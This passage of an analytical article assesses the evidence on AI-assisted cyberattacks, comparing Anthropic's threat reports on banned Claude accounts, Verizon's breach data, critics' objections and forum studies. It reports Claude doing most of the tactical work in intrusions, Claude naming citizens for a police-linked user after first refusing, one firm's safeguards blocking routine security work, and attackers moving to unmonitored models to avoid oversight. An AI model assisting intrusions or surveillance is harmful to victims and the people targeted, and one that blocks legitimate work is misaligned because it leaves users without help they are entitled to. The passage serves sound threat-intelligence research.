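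Guru and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the skill grade and found that the order of the accounts hardly changed, with the top six staying in the same order. This shows that the grade didn't create the high scores, but it isn't good evidence that skill is unimportant. Skill was only one of four inputs to a part of the score worth 35 points, so removing it was unlikely to reorder many accounts.

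The study also has no comparison group of attackers who worked without AI, so it can show that users with little apparent skill asked for advanced help, but not how much less they would have achieved without Claude. The case of the British ransomware seller is better evidence on that point, because Anthropic could see which parts of the work the seller seemed unable to do alone.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examines nearly the same accounts and reaches a less alarming conclusion, that AI was mainly automating attacks that defenders already knew how to detect. Most of the malware and tools that people developed with AI relied on well-known techniques, and the median technique already appeared in 55 known examples of malware. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

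Verizon and Anthropic can both be right, because a technique can be familiar to defenders and still too difficult for a beginner to use without help. According to CGTN (2026), Verizon also warned that its assessment might already be out of date because AI was advancing quickly.

Verizon is not a fully independent check on Anthropic. Its data on AI misuse came from Anthropic, and CGTN reports that Anthropic had given Verizon and other organisations early access to its Mythos model for defensive work.

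### What critics said about the evidence

Security researchers had questioned Anthropic's evidence before this study, when the company published its report on GTG-1002 in November 2025. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

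Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the study of banned accounts, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Sharing them would have helped the recipients look for the attackers, but everyone else still had to trust what Anthropic said.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Network addresses don't show this, so finding out would require examples of Claude's work, including its failures, or an outside auditor with access to the conversations.

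Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but CyberScoop does not report how he arrived at that number. Klein also said that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and that people had done it. If so, the campaign took considerable skill to set up, and it is poor evidence of what a beginner could have done at the time.

Other critics doubted that the model would have cooperated so much with the attackers. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users struggle. However, Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% was the share of the tactical work that Claude carried out, not the share of requests it accepted. Claude could have refused many requests and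 still done most of the work.

Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, accepted that AI had probably replaced the person who would normally operate the tools. Mitchell thought defenders faced nothing new but had less time to notice an attack. Verizon reached a similar conclusion six months later.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. That is possible, but the attackers may simply have preferred the better model. The Chinese defence researcher who planned attacks on air defences used Claude despite having a private model.

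Press coverage sometimes made the campaign sound more successful than it was. CyberScoop began its article by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of confirmed intrusions.

Anthropic has since published more detail. In the June study, Guru and colleagues described what Claude did inside victims' networks and said that a person had directed the final download of the stolen data. The September report is more detailed on some of its cases. For the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, Anthropic named malware, gave an operator's online alias, published indicators of compromise and cited Microsoft's earlier findings about the same methods.

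These additions largely address Beaumont's objection for the newer cases, because other investigators can now search for the same traces. They do little to address Easterly's, because traces on a victim's computer seldom show whether a person or a model chose the next step.

Repetition can also make a single source look like several. MITRE has added the GTG-1002 campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue, but the entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, cites Anthropic's own report as its evidence.

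### What the publishers have to gain

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that case studies from security companies and the press are far from objective, because the companies and journalists who write them have an incentive to present small experiments with AI as a major development.

AI developers have similar incentives. They can advertise a model's capabilities by reporting a dramatic attack, and their monitoring by reporting a ban. Anthropic also had investors to consider, since it has announced that it confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public in the United States. TechRadar reports that some researchers suspected marketing, or an attempt to promote the idea of a US-China AI race.

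An incentive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false, but it can help readers decide which claims need the most support. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that Claude first refused to help a Chinese police-linked user and then named ten citizens for "control", so that admission is fairly credible. The claim that one person with Claude can do the work of a whole team needs more support because, although it sounds like a confession, it also makes the product look powerful to customers.

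### Evidence from criminal forums

Hughes and colleagues avoided the biases of ban records by studying what people wrote on cybercrime forums. A forum can include people who tried a model and gave up, and a ban list would miss them. The researchers selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025 from a collection of more than 100 million posts. They analysed about 3,200 of these discussions closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

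They found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime. It mainly helped people who could already program, who used it for the same routine questions as other programmers. Unskilled users got little from AI coding tools because they could already use scripts that other people had written. AI made more difference to schemes that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, some romance scams and the manipulation of search results.

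Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that safeguards, together with competition among criminals for the same limited profits, were having an effect. This is the best independent support for the idea that safeguards stop unskilled users. However, a beginner who already has a working script may not care whether a model refuses, so limited use of AI doesn't prove that safeguards are responsible.

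Forum posts are biased evidence too, because people boast and advertise there, and successful criminals may have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out serious organised crime and state groups, so their work can't show whether safeguards stop the most capable attackers.

Their findings seem to conflict with those of Guru and colleagues, who saw people with little skill using Claude in live intrusions, but the two groups studied different people. Neither the forums nor Anthropic's records show what proportion of unskilled users get serious help. If five in every 100 did and the rest got nowhere, a forum would contain many discouraged beginners, and Anthropic's records would contain the five who made enough progress to attract an investigator.

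### Competing readings and what they predict

Anthropic wrote in September that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) interprets the study of banned accounts similarly. The law firm argues that a complete attack used to require skills that most would-be attackers lacked, and that this "filter is weakening". The filter is the difficulty of hacking, not a developer's safeguards, but if hacking gets easier, those safeguards have more people to stop.

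Mishcon de Reya also thinks the most capable attackers may avoid monitored models, which would mean that Anthropic's data understates what they do. The firm doubts that the safeguards restrict the right people, because in its own tests Fable's safeguards interrupted routine work by security professionals that would not have helped an attacker. The firm agrees with the second half of the filtering claim and adds that honest users bear much of the burden.

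In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that such reports would reveal attackers' activity only for a short time, because by the next year attackers would run models on their own machines, where nobody could observe them in this way.

Other specialists put more weight on how well potential victims defend themselves. Verizon advises strengthening basic security, though it doesn't argue against restricting models. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the most critical known flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. If attackers mostly use familiar methods, fixing these flaws would protect victims regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, if any.

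| Reading | Closest published position | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold back unskilled users | Hughes and colleagues | Beginners keep relying on ready-made scripts, and few of them run whole intrusions with AI |
| AI supplies the skill that attackers lack | Anthropic, Mishcon de Reya | More beginners run whole intrusions, according to victims' evidence as well as developers' records |
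| Capable attackers leave monitored models | Schneier | Developers catch fewer capable groups, while investigators find more AI-assisted attacks that no developer can trace |
| Basic defences matter most | Verizon | Breaches depend mainly on how quickly organisations fix known flaws |

Schneier's forecast was at least too early, because developers were still catching capable state groups throughout 2026, including one that Anthropic's evidence links to Midnight Blizzard. Some attackers did move part of their work to open-weight models, as he expected. Any group that moved completely would have disappeared from the developers' records, so their reports can't show how many did.

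Ban records alone also can't distinguish between two of these readings, because the average skill of banned users would fall in both cases. It would fall if AI makes beginners more dangerous, since developers would catch more beginners doing advanced work. It would also fall if experts move to private models, since beginners would make up a larger share of the users who remain.

Investigators could use evidence from victims to count the break-ins that show signs of AI use, then ask the main developers whether they can match each one to an account. A growing number of skilled attacks without a match would suggest that experts had left these developers' services. A growing number of attacks by beginners, most of them matched to commercial accounts, would suggest that the safeguards were failing to stop unskilled users.

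The breach figures published so far are too broad to show what uncaught users did with AI. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 20% a year earlier. Mishcon de Reya sees this as support for its view that AI is making attackers more capable. But organisations also took longer to fix their flaws over roughly the same period, which could have caused the increase on its own.
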